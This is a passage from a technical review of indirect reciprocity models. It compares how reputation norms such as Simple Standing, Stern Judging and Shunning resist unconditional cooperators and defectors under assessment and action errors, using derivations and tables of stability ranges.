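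Let q be the probability that an observer thinks well of a recipient whom the donor thinks badly of. Under L3, observers who think badly of the recipient approve of the donor whatever the donor does. The donor's choice therefore affects only the opinions of observers who think well of the recipient, and they will usually label the donor good for helping and bad for refusing. Allowing for assessment errors, their formula implies that helping a person one thinks badly of pays when

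q(1 − 2e)b > c.

When errors are rare, q is about one half and the limit is again 2. Dev's case has the same q, because most others think well of one of the two people he thinks badly of.

This second derivation covers more mutants than the first. Murase and Hilbe compared L3's action rule with every other action rule based on the donor's opinion of the recipient, including rules that help with some probability. For b/c between about 1 and 2, L3's rule of helping good recipients and refusing bad ones earns more than any alternative. Above 2, the best action rule is ALLC, so no other mutant of this kind could invade L3 at a lower b/c than ALLC can. Their model does not cover L1, L4 or L7, in which observers also consider the donor's earlier reputation.

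Murase and Hilbe also simulated a population of 100 people who followed L3, saw every act and mislabeled 2 percent of what they saw. The simulated people helped 96 percent of the time, as the formula 1 − 2e predicts.

The upper limit depends on people disagreeing about recipients. If everyone shares the same opinions, q is zero and no one is alone in thinking badly of a recipient. This is why Peña and colleagues could find these four norms stable under public assessment in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game.

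### Why more valuable help makes the norm less stable

As the benefit b grows, cooperation becomes more secure against defectors, because a good reputation becomes more valuable and ALLD loses more by refusing everyone. But players also lose more from each refusal that others condemn, while a refusal still saves only c. Above b/c = 2, they do best to protect their reputations by refusing no one, including the people whom the norm requires them to refuse.

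A population that follows L3 can therefore lose its stability simply because help becomes more valuable. If c = 1 and b rises from 1.5 to 3, the payoff of norm followers quadruples, from 0.49 to 1.96, yet they resist ALLC only at the lower benefit. Their action rule does not depend on b, so they refuse just as often at the higher benefit, even though each mistaken refusal loses them twice as much benefit.

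### How larger errors and action errors move the limits

The limits of 1 and 2 apply when there are no action errors and assessment errors are rare. For other error rates, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate the stability ranges numerically. Their equations give the following ranges of b/c for L3.

| Assessment errors | No action errors | 3 percent action errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.03 to 2.00 | 1.10 to 4.7 |
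| 10 percent | 1.44 to 2.18 | 1.54 to 2.46 |
| 20 percent | 2.26 to 2.83 | 2.42 to 3.05 |

Without action errors, the upper limit rises as observers become less reliable. They condemn mistaken refusals less consistently, so norm followers lose less from these refusals. The factor 1 − 2e in the inequality above represents this effect. But less reliable observers also label ALLD good more often, which raises the lower limit even faster. The width of the stability range therefore falls from nearly 1 with 1 percent assessment errors to less than 0.6 with 20 percent.

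Action errors have a larger effect when assessment errors are rare. If a donor intends to help a good recipient and fails, nearly everyone labels the donor bad. Norm followers can then refuse to help this donor, with general approval. An ALLC player helps anyway, which lowers its payoff and earns it no better reputation than refusing would have.

The limit can be estimated by counting refusals, as in Dev's case. When both kinds of error are rare, a norm follower thinks badly of about *a* + 2e of the recipients he meets. Most others think well of only e of them. Each refusal that others condemn therefore comes with enough justified refusals to bring the total to (*a* + 2e)/e, and the upper limit is roughly

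b/c = 2 + *a*/e.

With 3 percent action errors and 1 percent assessment errors, one refusal in five is mistaken and the estimate is 5, slightly above the 4.7 in the table. If assessment errors become rarer while action errors stay at 3 percent, the upper limit rises indefinitely.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki describe their results as robust to removing the 3 percent rate of action errors. The division into three types does hold, but the upper limit is less robust, falling from 4.7 to 2.00 with assessment errors at 1 percent. The limit of 2 is therefore a poor guide to populations in which people often fail to help but rarely misjudge what they see, and a better one where misjudgment is the more common mistake.

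The upper limit also depends on how consistently the mutant helps. In their earlier study of second-order norms, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested L3 against a mutant called ALLG, which intends to label everyone good and helps those it labels good. Unlike ALLC, ALLG makes assessment errors, so with an error rate of 10 percent it refuses one recipient in ten. Without action errors, it can invade L3 only when b/c exceeds 4.376, about twice the limit of 2.18 for ALLC. Because ALLG refuses people at random, on average about 82 percent of observers think well of the person refused. Most therefore condemn the refusal, and ALLG loses much of the advantage that ALLC gets from never refusing.

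The same study includes mutants who judge others by image scoring, labeling donors good for any help and bad for any refusal. At the same error rates, these mutants invade L3 when b/c is below 1.92, whereas ALLD invades only below 1.44. If both ALLC and image-scoring mutants can appear, L3 therefore resists invasion only when b/c is between 1.92 and 2.18.

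## How do stricter norms keep unconditional cooperators out, and at what cost?

Observers who follow L2 or L5 think worse of a good donor for helping a bad recipient. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) help bad recipients more often than anyone else, so their reputations should suffer. The size of this effect depends on how much people agree about who is bad.

### When everyone agrees about the recipient

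Suppose nearly everyone thinks badly of Gus, who recently refused to help someone with a good reputation. Dev, who follows L5, refuses to help Gus. Observers consider this justified, because Norm(D,B,G) = G, and Dev keeps his good reputation. Finn, the unconditional cooperator, helps Gus. Observers apply the pivotal judgment, Norm(C,B,G) = B, and nearly everyone now thinks badly of Finn.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki use a case like this to explain why ALLC invades L2 and L5 less easily than it invades the Type 1 norms. Observers can tell the two donors apart because only the norm follower gets a good reputation.

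Under L2 and L5, observers approve of any help from a bad donor, so Finn's bad name lasts only until his next turn as a donor. It lowers his payoff by about b on average, as Dev's bad name does under Type 1. Helping Gus therefore lowers Finn's payoff by about b + c in total, compared with only c under Type 1.

### When people disagree about the recipient

Dev also refuses some people whom only he thinks badly of. When errors are rare and none are action errors, he meets about one such person for every person like Gus. The limit of 2 for Type 1 norms came from this same ratio. Under Type 2, the two donors fare as follows.

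| Recipient whom Dev thinks badly of | Dev refuses | Finn helps |
|---|---|---|
| Most others think badly of the recipient too | Keeps his good name | Loses his good name |
| Most others think well of the recipient | Loses his good name | Keeps his good name |

Finn and Dev each lose their good name once. Finn also bears a cost of 2c for help that Dev did not give, so Dev has the higher payoff however large b is. Under Type 1, Finn keeps his good name in both rows and gains b in return for the 2c.

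In this count, the pivotal judgment thus cancels the advantage Finn has under Type 1 but does not give him a worse reputation than Dev. The first row of the table fits the idea that observers detect unconditional cooperators, but in the second row Dev is also judged bad at times.

The case in the second row never arises under public assessment. Peña and colleagues proved that, without action errors, observers under public L2 and L6 rate norm followers good strictly more often than any mutant with a different action rule. This does not hold for either norm under private assessment.

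### What the equation for mutants implies

The count above is approximate. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's equation for the average goodness of a mutant is more exact, and it has a simple interpretation for ALLC.

Take one observer, and let p be the average goodness of norm followers. Ignore action errors and, for now, new assessment errors. If the observer thinks badly of Finn, Finn's next act restores his good name. If the observer thinks well of Finn, he keeps his good name only when the observer also thinks well of the recipient, which has probability p. Let x be the share of the time that the observer thinks well of Finn. Then

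x = (1 − x) + xp, so x = 1/(2 − p).

This is never below p, since it exceeds p by (1 − p)²/(2 − p). Finn therefore has a slightly better reputation than the norm followers, even though observers disapprove of some of his help. This is because he always regains a good reputation at the first opportunity, while a norm follower who has lost his may next meet someone he thinks badly of and refuse to help.

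The gain is small, however. If p is 0.8, Finn's goodness is 0.833, so he receives help about 3.3 percentage points more often than norm followers do. He gives help 20 percentage points more often. The extra help he receives is worth its cost only if b/c exceeds

(2 − p)/(1 − p),

which is 6 when p is 0.8.

This figure is an illustration and is probably too low. Average goodness falls to 0.8 because observers make mistakes, and those mistakes lower Finn's goodness as well. If observers mislabel a fraction e of acts, his goodness is

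(1 − e)/(1 + (1 − 2e)(1 − p)).

Without action errors, L5 produces an average goodness of about 0.8 when e is 2 percent. Finn's goodness is then 0.822, and the limit on b/c is about 9. This limit depends on a small difference between two reputations, so a change of one percentage point in Finn's goodness moves the limit by half.

### The stability ranges of L2 and L5

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki present the stability ranges of L2 and L5 as shaded areas on a graph. Solving their equations gives the approximate values below. Each cell shows the cooperation level, followed by the range of b/c in which neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade. L3 is the example of Type 1.

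| Assessment errors | Action errors | L3 (Type 1) | L2 (Type 2) | L5 (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 98 percent; 1.03 to 2.00 | 83 percent; 1.03 to 8.8 | 86 percent; 1.2 to 12 |
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 92 percent; 1.10 to 4.7 | 80 percent; 1.12 to 23 | 82 percent; above 1.3 |
| 10 percent | None | 82 percent; 1.44 to 2.18 | 64 percent; 1.6 to 5.0 | 64 percent; 2.6 to 6.1 |
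| 10 percent | 3 percent | 78 percent; 1.54 to 2.46 | 64 percent; 1.7 to 5.5 | 63 percent; 2.8 to 6.6 |

The second row agrees with the cooperation level of about 0.8 that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report for Type 2 when assessment errors are rare. The ranges also agree with their main finding, because in every row L2 and L5 have an upper limit at least twice as high as L3 does, and a lower cooperation level.

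Action errors matter a lot when assessment errors are rare. Donors who fail to help by accident become people like Gus, in the first row of the earlier table, where Dev keeps his good name and Finn loses his. With 3 percent action errors and 1 percent assessment errors, there are enough of them under L5 to make ALLC's average goodness slightly lower than that of norm followers. ALLC then receives less help and gives more, so it cannot invade at any b/c. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's explanation is fully correct in this case.

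Under L2, at the same error rates, ALLC still has a slightly better reputation than norm followers, with a goodness of about 82 percent against 81 percent, but it profits from this only when b/c reaches about 23.

With 10 percent assessment errors, people agree too little about reputations for action errors to matter much. Few people are bad in nearly everyone's eyes, and ALLC has the better reputation under both norms. The upper limits are 5 to 7, still well above the limit of about 2.5 for L3.

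### Weaker protection against defectors

L2 and L5 are stable over wider ranges of b/c than L3, but neither range contains L3's. With 10 percent assessment errors and 3 percent action errors, L3 is stable at b/c = 1.6, while unconditional defectors (ALLD) can invade both L2 and L5. At b/c = 2, L2 and L3 are stable and L5 is not. At these error rates, L3 and L5 are never stable at the same b/c.

This is partly because cooperation is lower, so norm followers receive less help from one another and have less to lose by defecting. L5 is also weaker because Norm(D,B,B) = G, which means observers approve when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. An unconditional defector therefore gets a good label whenever the observer thinks the recipient is bad. Under L2, Norm(D,B,B) = B, so a defector with a bad reputation cannot improve it by refusing anyone. At the error rates just mentioned, about 40 percent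 of observers consider an ALLD mutant good under L5, compared with 18 percent under L2.

L2 is therefore the safer choice when the benefit of help is only slightly greater than its cost, and L5 is safer when the benefit is much greater, even though both are strict norms that make the same pivotal judgment.

### Why disapproval alone is not enough

L6 and L8 include the same pivotal judgment as L2 and L5, but observers who use L6 or L8 disagree so much that they can no longer recognise defectors.

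Under L6, or Stern Judging, average goodness is one half. If a mutant in such a population helps someone, the half of observers who think well of the recipient approve of the mutant, and the other half disapprove. If the mutant refuses to help, those who think well of the recipient disapprove and the rest approve. The mutant's goodness is therefore one half whether it helps or refuses, and assessment errors don't change this because they are equally common in both directions.

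The payoffs follow directly. Ignoring action errors, everyone receives help half of the time, and the three kinds of player earn:

- Norm followers: b/2 − c/2
- ALLC: b/2 − c
- ALLD: b/2

Under L6, unconditional cooperators (ALLC) always earn c/2 less than norm followers, so the norm resists them at every b/c. But unconditional defectors (ALLD) always earn c/2 more than norm followers, however large the benefit, because a person's actions don't affect how much help they get.

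*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) gives the same argument for private assessment: defectors never incur the cost of cooperation, so they always do better than discriminators, who incur it half of the time. Murase and Hilbe reach this result for L6 by considering the donor's incentives. When all observers see each act but judge it privately, a donor's opinion of a recipient doesn't predict anyone else's, so the donor gains nothing by acting on it. This makes the L6 action rule unstable at any b/c.

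In their study of second-order norms, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that L6 performs exactly like the norm under which observers give the opposite label in every case, which illustrates how little the labels mean.

L8 does slightly better. With 10 percent assessment errors and no action errors, about 28 percent of observers think well of a norm follower and about 24 percent of an unconditional defector. Norm followers therefore receive more help than defectors, but the difference is so small that it outweighs the cost of helping only when b/c exceeds about 6. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki put this lower limit at roughly 5 to 10 or more across error rates, which they consider unrealistically high.

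L8 is vulnerable because most people have a bad reputation. A defector therefore mostly refuses to help people whom observers consider bad, and an observer who happens to consider the defector good will approve of those refusals. Meanwhile, norm followers lose their good reputation with many observers by helping people whom those observers consider bad.

Shunning, an even harsher norm outside the leading eight, shows the same pattern. Observers approve only of helping a good recipient, so they judge people bad whether they help or refuse a bad one. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested Shunning against all 15 other second-order norms. With 10 percent assessment errors and no action errors, it was stable only for b/c between 5.96 and 6.43. When errors are rare, people who follow it cooperate only about as often as observers make mistakes, so a 1 percent error rate would give roughly 1 percent cooperation.

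Under L2 and L5, forgiving bad donors keeps average goodness high enough for observers to distinguish norm followers from defectors. Disapproval of the pivotal act can then keep ALLC out.

### What strictness costs

Norm followers earn (b − c) times their cooperation level, so a stricter norm lowers their payoff and their cooperation by the same percentage, whatever the values of b and c.

With 1 percent assessment errors and 3 percent action errors, payoffs are about 14 percent lower under L2 and about 11 percent lower under L5 than under L3. With 10 percent assessment errors, they are about 18 percent lower under L2 and about 20 percent lower under L5. The table gives payoffs for the first pair of error rates, with c = 1.

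| Benefit b | L3 | L2 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 8.32 | 7.16 | 7.38 |

A population that uses L2 or L5 loses this payoff even if no unconditional cooperator ever appears. At b = 2 and b = 4, all three norms resist both ALLC and ALLD, so the loss brings no added protection against either mutant.

The loss of cooperation under stricter norms shrinks slowly as observers become more accurate. The cooperation level of about 0.8 is typical of error rates near 1 percent, and lower error rates allow more cooperation. If there are no action errors, each act adds new mistaken opinions at a rate of e. Under Type 2, observers who think badly of a recipient pass on that doubt unless they also think badly of the donor. When bad opinions are rare, observers think badly of both at a rate proportional to the square of the frequency of bad opinions.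 The two effects balance when that square is proportional to e, so the shortfall in cooperation is proportional to the square root of e.

For small e, this works out to a shortfall from full cooperation of about √(2e) under L5 and 2√e under L2, but only 2e under Type 1. If observers mislabel one act in 10,000, the shortfall is about 1.4 percentage points under L5, 2 points under L2, and 0.02 points under Type 1. To halve the shortfall under Type 2, observers must make only a quarter as many mistakes.

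When help is valuable enough, unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can invade the more cooperative norm, L3. At b = 10, people who follow L3 earn about 16 percent more than people who follow L2, but only as long as everyone follows L3. An unconditional cooperator among them would earn slightly more than they do, whereas under L2 or L5 an unconditional cooperator would earn less than everyone else.

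## How can each effect be traced to a single judgment?

L2 resists unconditional cooperators (ALLC) better than L3 but produces less cooperation. The two norms differ in how they judge the pivotal act, how they judge a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, and what they prescribe when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. Comparing L2 with L3 therefore cannot show which difference is responsible. Isolating the effect of the pivotal judgment requires pairs of norms that differ only in that judgment, and the leading eight contain four such pairs.

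### Four matched pairs

The leading eight cover every combination of the three free entries exactly once, which experimenters call a factorial design. With this design, an experimenter can change one factor while holding the others fixed, then check whether the effect is the same at other values of those factors.

L1 and L2 have the same action rule and differ only in the pivotal judgment, Norm(C,B,G). The same is true of L3 and L5, L4 and L6, and L7 and L8. The table compares the pairs at a 10 percent assessment error rate with no action errors, using approximate solutions of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's equations. Each cell gives the cooperation level, followed by the range of b/c in which neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade.

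| Norm(C,B,B) | Norm(D,B,B) | Pivotal act rated good | Pivotal act rated bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | L1: 83 percent; 1.3 to 2.2 | L2: 64 percent; 1.6 to 5.0 |
| Good | Good | L3: 82 percent; 1.4 to 2.2 | L5: 64 percent; 2.6 to 6.1 |
| Bad | Good | L4: 77 percent; 1.6 to 2.2 | L6: 50 percent; no range |
| Bad | Bad | L7: 73 percent; 1.2 to 1.9 | L8: 28 percent; 6 to 16 |

In every pair, rating the pivotal act bad lowers cooperation and makes it harder for ALLC to invade. The upper limit on b/c at least doubles in three pairs, and ALLC cannot invade under L6. Since nothing else changes within a pair, the pivotal judgment must cause both effects, at least among these eight norms.

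The lower limit also rises in every pair, so disapproval of the pivotal act makes it easier for unconditional defectors (ALLD) to invade. The stability range widens only if the upper limit rises more than the lower one. Between L4 and L6, the lower limit rises so far that no range is left. L8 has the widest range in the table, but the benefit of help must be at least six times its cost, and people then help only 28 percent of the time.

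### The cost of disapproval depends on a second entry

Disapproving of the pivotal act lowers cooperation by between a fifth and a quarter when Norm(C,B,B) is good (the L1–L2 and L3–L5 pairs). When Norm(C,B,B) is bad, it lowers cooperation by about a third in the L4–L6 pair and about three fifths in the L7–L8 pair.

The contrast is sharper when errors are rare. With 1 percent assessment errors, cooperation falls from 98 percent under L3 to 86 percent under L5, but from 98 percent under L4 to 50 percent under L6. The pivotal judgment's effect on cooperation therefore depends on whether a donor with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping anybody.

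Comparing L3 with L4, and L5 with L6, isolates Norm(C,B,B) in the same way, because each pair differs only in that entry. Changing it from good to bad lowers cooperation from 82 to 77 percent in the first pair and leaves the upper limit on b/c almost unchanged. In the second pair, the change lowers cooperation from 64 to 50 percent and eliminates the stability range. The entry matters little when observers approve of the pivotal act, because few donors are bad in that case. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call the entry another key pivot, which is a fair description for norms that disapprove of the pivotal act.

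### The label for a bad donor who refuses

L4 and L7 differ only in Norm(D,B,B), as do L6 and L8. Under L4 and L6, but not L7 and L8, a bad donor can regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad person.

This entry mostly affects defectors. With 10 percent assessment errors, 28 percent of observers think well of an ALLD mutant under L4, but only 13 percent do under L7. L7 can therefore keep defectors out at a lower b/c than L4.

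But norm followers with a bad reputation also find it harder to recover, and cooperation falls from 77 to 73 percent. Mistaken refusals then do more damage to the people who make them. ALLC never refuses anyone on purpose, so it gains an advantage sooner, and the upper limit falls from 2.2 to 1.9. Resistance to ALLC therefore depends on more than the pivotal judgment, although that judgment has by far the larger effect. As errors become rare, the upper limits for L4 and L7 both approach 2, and the difference between them disappears.

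The same change from L6 to L8 lowers cooperation from 50 to 28 percent but makes norm followers slightly distinguishable from defectors. That slight distinction is why L8 has a stability range and L6 has none.

### Four pairs that mix two causes

The remaining pairs differ in an action as well as a judgment, so any difference in their results could come from either. L1 and L3 differ in Norm(D,B,B) and also in Action(B,B), because a bad donor helps a bad recipient under L1 but refuses under L3. The same is true of L2 and L5. L1 and L7 differ in Norm(C,B,B) and Action(B,B), as do L2 and L8.

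For L1 and L3, the effect of the action rule can be partly separated from the effect of reputations. With 10 percent assessment errors and no action errors, people who follow L1 think badly of themselves 10 percent of the time and of about 19 percent of recipients. Both are true in about 2 percent of their turns as donor, when they give help that followers of L3 would withhold. Average goodness is almost identical under the two norms, at 81 to 82 percent, so the slightly higher cooperation under L1 comes from the action rule, not from better reputations.

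### A smaller comparison with more mutants

In an earlier study of second-order norms, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki made the same kind of comparison with a wider set of mutants. They tested each of the 16 norms against rare mutants who followed each of the other 15. Everyone used the same action rule, so the norms differed only in their assessment rules, which have four entries each.

Four of the norms approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing to help one. They differ only in how observers judge donors who meet a bad recipient. The table gives each norm's cooperation level at 10 percent assessment errors and no action errors, followed by the range of b/c in which none of the other 15 norms can invade it.

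| | Refusing a bad recipient is good | Refusing a bad recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a bad recipient is good | Simple Standing (L3): 82 percent; 1.92 to 4.38 | Image scoring: 50 percent; no range |
| Helping a bad recipient is bad | Stern Judging (L6): 50 percent; no range | Shunning: 11 percent; 5.96 to 6.43 |

Simple Standing is the only one of the four that combines high cooperation with stability, and it needs observers to approve of both justified refusals and help for bad recipients. Without the first approval it becomes image scoring, and without the second it becomes Stern Judging. Apart from Simple Standing and Shunning, the only stable norm among the 16 was the one under which observers call everyone bad and nobody intends to help. The limits for L3 differ from those in the previous table because the mutants differ.

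This comparison of second-order norms cannot isolate the judgment responsible for the effect. Second-order norms ignore the donor's reputation, so changing the judgment of help given to bad recipients changes both Norm(C,B,G), for good donors, and Norm(C,B,B), for bad donors.

The study also shows that one norm can be more stable than another without being able to replace it. Stern Judging mutants can invade a Simple Standing population only when b/c is below about 1.31, but Simple Standing mutants can never invade a Stern Judging population. Everyone in that population receives help half the time, whatever they do. The mutants judge others more kindly, so they would help more often, about 64 percent of the time, without receiving any more help in return.

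### Removing whole norms

A population may need some norms to start cooperating and others to keep cooperating. Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017), in *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, looked for the first kind using a technique from genetics. Geneticists disable one gene and observe what goes wrong in the animal. Yamamoto and colleagues removed one of the 16 second-order norms and observed whether cooperation could still evolve.

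Yamamoto and colleagues simulated 500 people with private opinions, each starting with a random norm. In every generation, each person took 500 turns as a donor. People then received new norms, built entry by entry from the norms of two others, who were more likely to be chosen if they had high payoffs. Each entry also had a 1 percent chance of flipping. The researchers forbade one norm, and whenever someone ended up with it, the program replaced it with another at random. They called a norm indispensable if forbidding it left average cooperation below 10 percent after 1,000 generations.

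Shunning and image scoring were indispensable with or without errors. Simple Standing was also indispensable when donors and observers each made mistakes 0.1 percent of the time. With errors, cooperation still evolved without Stern Judging if the benefit was large enough, but without errors, removing Stern Judging limited cooperation to about 30 percent.

Shunning is important even though people who follow it hardly cooperate with one another once errors accumulate. It matters early, when most people call everyone bad and help no one. Shunning can displace that norm with help from a minority who use image scoring, and more tolerant norms can then displace Shunning. In the resulting cooperative populations, the surviving norms all approved of help whether the recipient was good or bad.

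Getting rid of defectors may therefore require observers who condemn help for bad recipients, even if observers who approve of such help sustain cooperation afterwards. A comparison of the leading eight could not show this, because it starts from a population in which everyone already follows the norm.

However, removing a norm removes a combination of four judgments, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them. It may also remove an intermediate step between other norms. For example, Shunning differs in only one judgment from image scoring, from Stern Judging and from the norm that assigns everyone a bad reputation, so a population without it has fewer short routes from defection to cooperation.

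### Small doubts and large errors

The continuous model of Lee and colleagues isolates the pivotal judgment algebraically. Whether small doubts grow in it depends on a quantity Q, where

Q = −1 + A_x + A_z + A_y(B_x + B_y).

The three A terms measure how strongly an observer's new opinion of the donor responds to the donor's previous reputation (x), the donor's act (y) and the recipient's reputation (z). The B terms measure how strongly a donor's help responds to the donor's own reputation (x) and the recipient's (y). Doubts shrink if Q is negative and grow if it is positive.

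For all of the leading eight, A_y and B_y are 1 while A_x and B_x are 0, so Q equals A_z. Q is 0 if observers rate the pivotal act good and 1 if they rate it bad. Norm(C,B,B) and Norm(D,B,B) do not appear because both apply to bad donors, and a population close to full cooperation has none. This is why the pivotal judgment matters more than the other two free entries when errors are rare.

The model accounts for only one side of the trade-off. Lee and colleagues also calculated when mutants with slightly different norms would do worse, but because everyone starts by helping fully, these mutants can only be slightly less generous than the norm. For L1, L3, L4 and L7, such mutants do worse whenever b/c is above 1. The calculation gives no upper limit on b/c because it includes no players like ALLC.

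When errors are frequent, the pivotal judgment no longer stands out from the others. In Le and Baek's population of people with different error rates, those who made more errors under L8 had clearly lower payoffs. Careful observers think badly of most others and save the cost of helping them. Careless observers mistakenly think well of more people and help them, but receive hardly any more help in return.

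Whether careless observers think better or worse of others depends on how the norm judges a population in which everyone is half good. As the recovery calculation showed, for L3 to L8 this depends on how many of the eight entries are good, so each entry counts equally. L6 and L7 make opposite pivotal judgments but have the same number of good entries, and carelessness has no effect on observers' opinions under either norm. Carelessness also has the same effect under L4 as under L5. The pivotal judgment outweighs the others only while most people have a good reputation, because only then are most donors good.

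### Searches beyond the leading eight

The eight norms are a small sample of the 256 third-order assessment rules, and an unusual one because Ohtsuki and Iwasa selected them for their success under public assessment. Comparing the matched pairs also cannot show how the effect of the pivotal judgment would change if one of the five shared entries were different. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call for a study of all 256 rules.

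Two earlier searches cover more rules. Okada let observers respond to each of the four combinations of act and recipient in four ways: label the donor good, label the donor bad, leave the label as it was, or reverse it. This also gives 4⁴ = 256 rules, though not the same 256. Okada tested each rule in a mixed population of ALLC, ALLD and people who follow the rule, with a 1 percent rate for each kind of error.

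At b/c = 1.2, only two rules sustained cooperation. Under both, observers approve of helping a good recipient, disapprove of refusing one, and approve of refusing a bad one. When a donor helps a bad recipient, observers label the donor good under one rule and leave the donor's label unchanged under the other. These are the assessment rules of L3 and L4. At b/c = 1.5, the assessment rules of L1 and L7 also sustained cooperation.

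Okada's search found exactly the four Type 1 assessment rules without starting from the leading eight. It also avoids the mixed causes described above, because everyone who follows a rule uses the same action rule. Other rules worked when b/c was at least 2, but they all let a good donor who helps a bad recipient stay good. Okada notes that this leniency "opens the door to invasion by ALLC", the other half of the trade-off.

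Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, examined all 256 third-order assessment rules under private assessment. They combined each rule with the usual action rule and added ALLC and ALLD, giving 258 strategies. They tested every strategy against every other in populations that began with an average goodness of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies resisted every mutant for at least some values of b/c, whatever the starting point. All 15 rate a good donor's help as good, whether the recipient is good or bad. Approving of the pivotal act was therefore necessary for stable cooperation in this model, but it was not sufficient. Of the 256 rules, 64 approve of both kinds of help, and only 15 of those qualified.

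Four of the 15 rules were stable at every b/c above 1. Three are the assessment rules of L1, L3 and L4. The fourth is not in the leading eight, because observers who use it judge a good donor to be bad for refusing to help a bad recipient. L7's assessment rule is not among the four. Under L7, average goodness in this model stays wherever it starts, so a population that begins in disagreement never reaches full cooperation.

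When Perret and colleagues added errors, none of the 15 remained stable, and only ALLD did. This seems to contradict Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, who found a range in which L3 is stable with errors.

### How many people see each act

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who sees each act. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone sees every act. Perret and colleagues assume a very large population in which only a few people see each act, and Okada makes a similar assumption.

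If everyone watches Gus refuse to help someone, nearly everyone will think badly of him for the same reason, so a donor who thinks badly of him can expect others to agree. But if only one person in a huge population sees each act, a donor's opinion of Gus and an observer's opinion of him probably depend on different acts. Their opinions are then independent, so the donor's opinion doesn't help him predict how the observer will judge him for refusing to help Gus.

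Helping Gus therefore improves the donor's reputation, on average, as much as helping anyone else does. The donor should help everyone if that gain is worth more than c and no one if it is worth less, so no value of b/c makes it strictly better to help only good recipients. Murase and Hilbe used this argument against L6, but with few observers it applies to every norm under which donors act on private opinions.

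For example, with 1 percent assessment errors and no action errors, L3's stability range is 1.03 to 2.00 under full observation. With very few observers, the equations give lower and upper limits that are both about 1.12, so there is no range.

Without errors, ALLC earns exactly as much as the norm followers, but even rare errors break this tie. Perret and colleagues count a tie as successful resistance, so their 15 strategies are stable in a weaker sense than the one Fujimoto and Ohtsuki use.

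Limited observation also increases the cost of disapproving of the pivotal act. Let g be average goodness under L5 when one person sees each act and errors are negligible. A donor who helps gets a good label unless the observer thinks badly of the recipient and well of the donor, so the chance of a good label is 1 − g(1 − g). A donor who refuses gets one if the observer thinks badly of the recipient, which has probability 1 − g. Since donors help with probability g, at equilibrium

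g = g[1 − g(1 − g)] + (1 − g)² = 1 − g + g³.

The solution g = 1 is unstable because small disagreements grow. The stable solution is about 0.62, so people help only 62 percent of the time, no matter how rare errors are. Under L3, cooperation still approaches 100 percent as errors become rare, though more slowly than with full observation. With 1 percent assessment errors, cooperation is about 91 percent, compared with 98 percent under full observation.

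The pivotal judgment therefore affects cooperation in the same direction whether few or many people see each act. Its effect on stability is less certain, because the stability ranges depend on observers having seen the same acts, and no one has calculated those ranges for all of the leading eight at intermediate levels of observation.

The ranges also cover only two kinds of mutant, ALLC and ALLD. Image-scoring mutants can invade L3 at some values of b/c where neither ALLC nor ALLD can.

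All of these studies assume that observers judge only the donor. Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2026 model, which Kobe University (2026) described in a press release. They searched more than a million combinations of norms under private assessment, including norms under which observers also change their opinion of the recipient. All 61 norms that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable were of this kind.

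## What happens to cooperation after unconditional cooperators enter?

An invasion condition shows whether a few unconditional cooperators (ALLC) earn more than the people around them, but not what happens as they multiply. Norm followers may drive them out again. The two may coexist if ALLC's advantage disappears at a certain share of the population. Or ALLC may take over completely, in which case cooperation stays high only until a defector (ALLD) arrives, because nobody refuses to help defectors.

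### Why ALLC's advantage shrinks as it spreads

A good reputation is valuable only because norm followers refuse to help people with a bad one. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) help everyone, so reputation matters less as they become more common.

For the Type 1 norms, the earlier payoff comparison extends to a mixed population. Suppose there are no action errors and observers mislabel a small fraction e of acts. Let z be the share of norm followers, with ALLC making up the rest. ALLC's goodness is still e higher than that of norm followers, but only norm followers act on it, so the extra help is worth zeb. Norm followers refuse ALLC recipients with probability e and one another with probability 2e, which saves them e(1 + z)c. ALLC therefore earns more than norm followers by

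e[zb − (1 + z)c].

When ALLC is rare, z is 1 and this equals e(b − 2c), as before. It falls as ALLC spreads and reaches zero when

z = c/(b − c).

If b/c is below 2, ALLC earns less than norm followers at every z and dies out. If b/c is above 2, ALLC spreads until the share of norm followers falls to c/(b − c). Below that share, norm followers earn more and recover, because even when almost everyone is ALLC, a norm follower receives help from nearly everyone and saves c with each refusal.

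### When defectors can follow

A rare defector in this mixture gets help from all the ALLC players and almost none of the norm followers, so it earns about (1 − z)b. Everyone else earns about b − c. Defectors therefore spread if z is below c/b.

| b/c | Share of norm followers at which they and ALLC earn the same | Share of norm followers below which defectors spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 percent | 33 percent |
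| 5 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 | 11 percent | 10 percent |

When norm followers and unconditional cooperators are in balance, the share of norm followers is always higher than the share needed to stop defectors from spreading. A very large population can therefore keep both kinds of cooperator and still resist defectors. But the margin is small when help is valuable relative to its cost. In a population of 50 with b/c = 5, there are about 12 norm followers at the balance, and defectors can spread once there are fewer than 10.

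Chance can easily remove three norm followers, because the payoff differences that would bring them back are tiny. With c = 1, b = 5 and 1 percent assessment errors, the payoffs of ALLC and norm followers differ by at most 0.03, out of a total of about 4. A single norm follower in a population of ALLC players would earn 0.01 more than the others, while a single defector would earn 1 more.

Defectors who are already present make it harder for ALLC to spread. ALLC players help defectors and norm followers do not, so each percentage point of defectors reduces ALLC's advantage by 0.01. In this example, ALLC has no advantage in a population with 3 percent defectors. When ALLC does spread, it replaces norm followers and makes the population more vulnerable to defectors.

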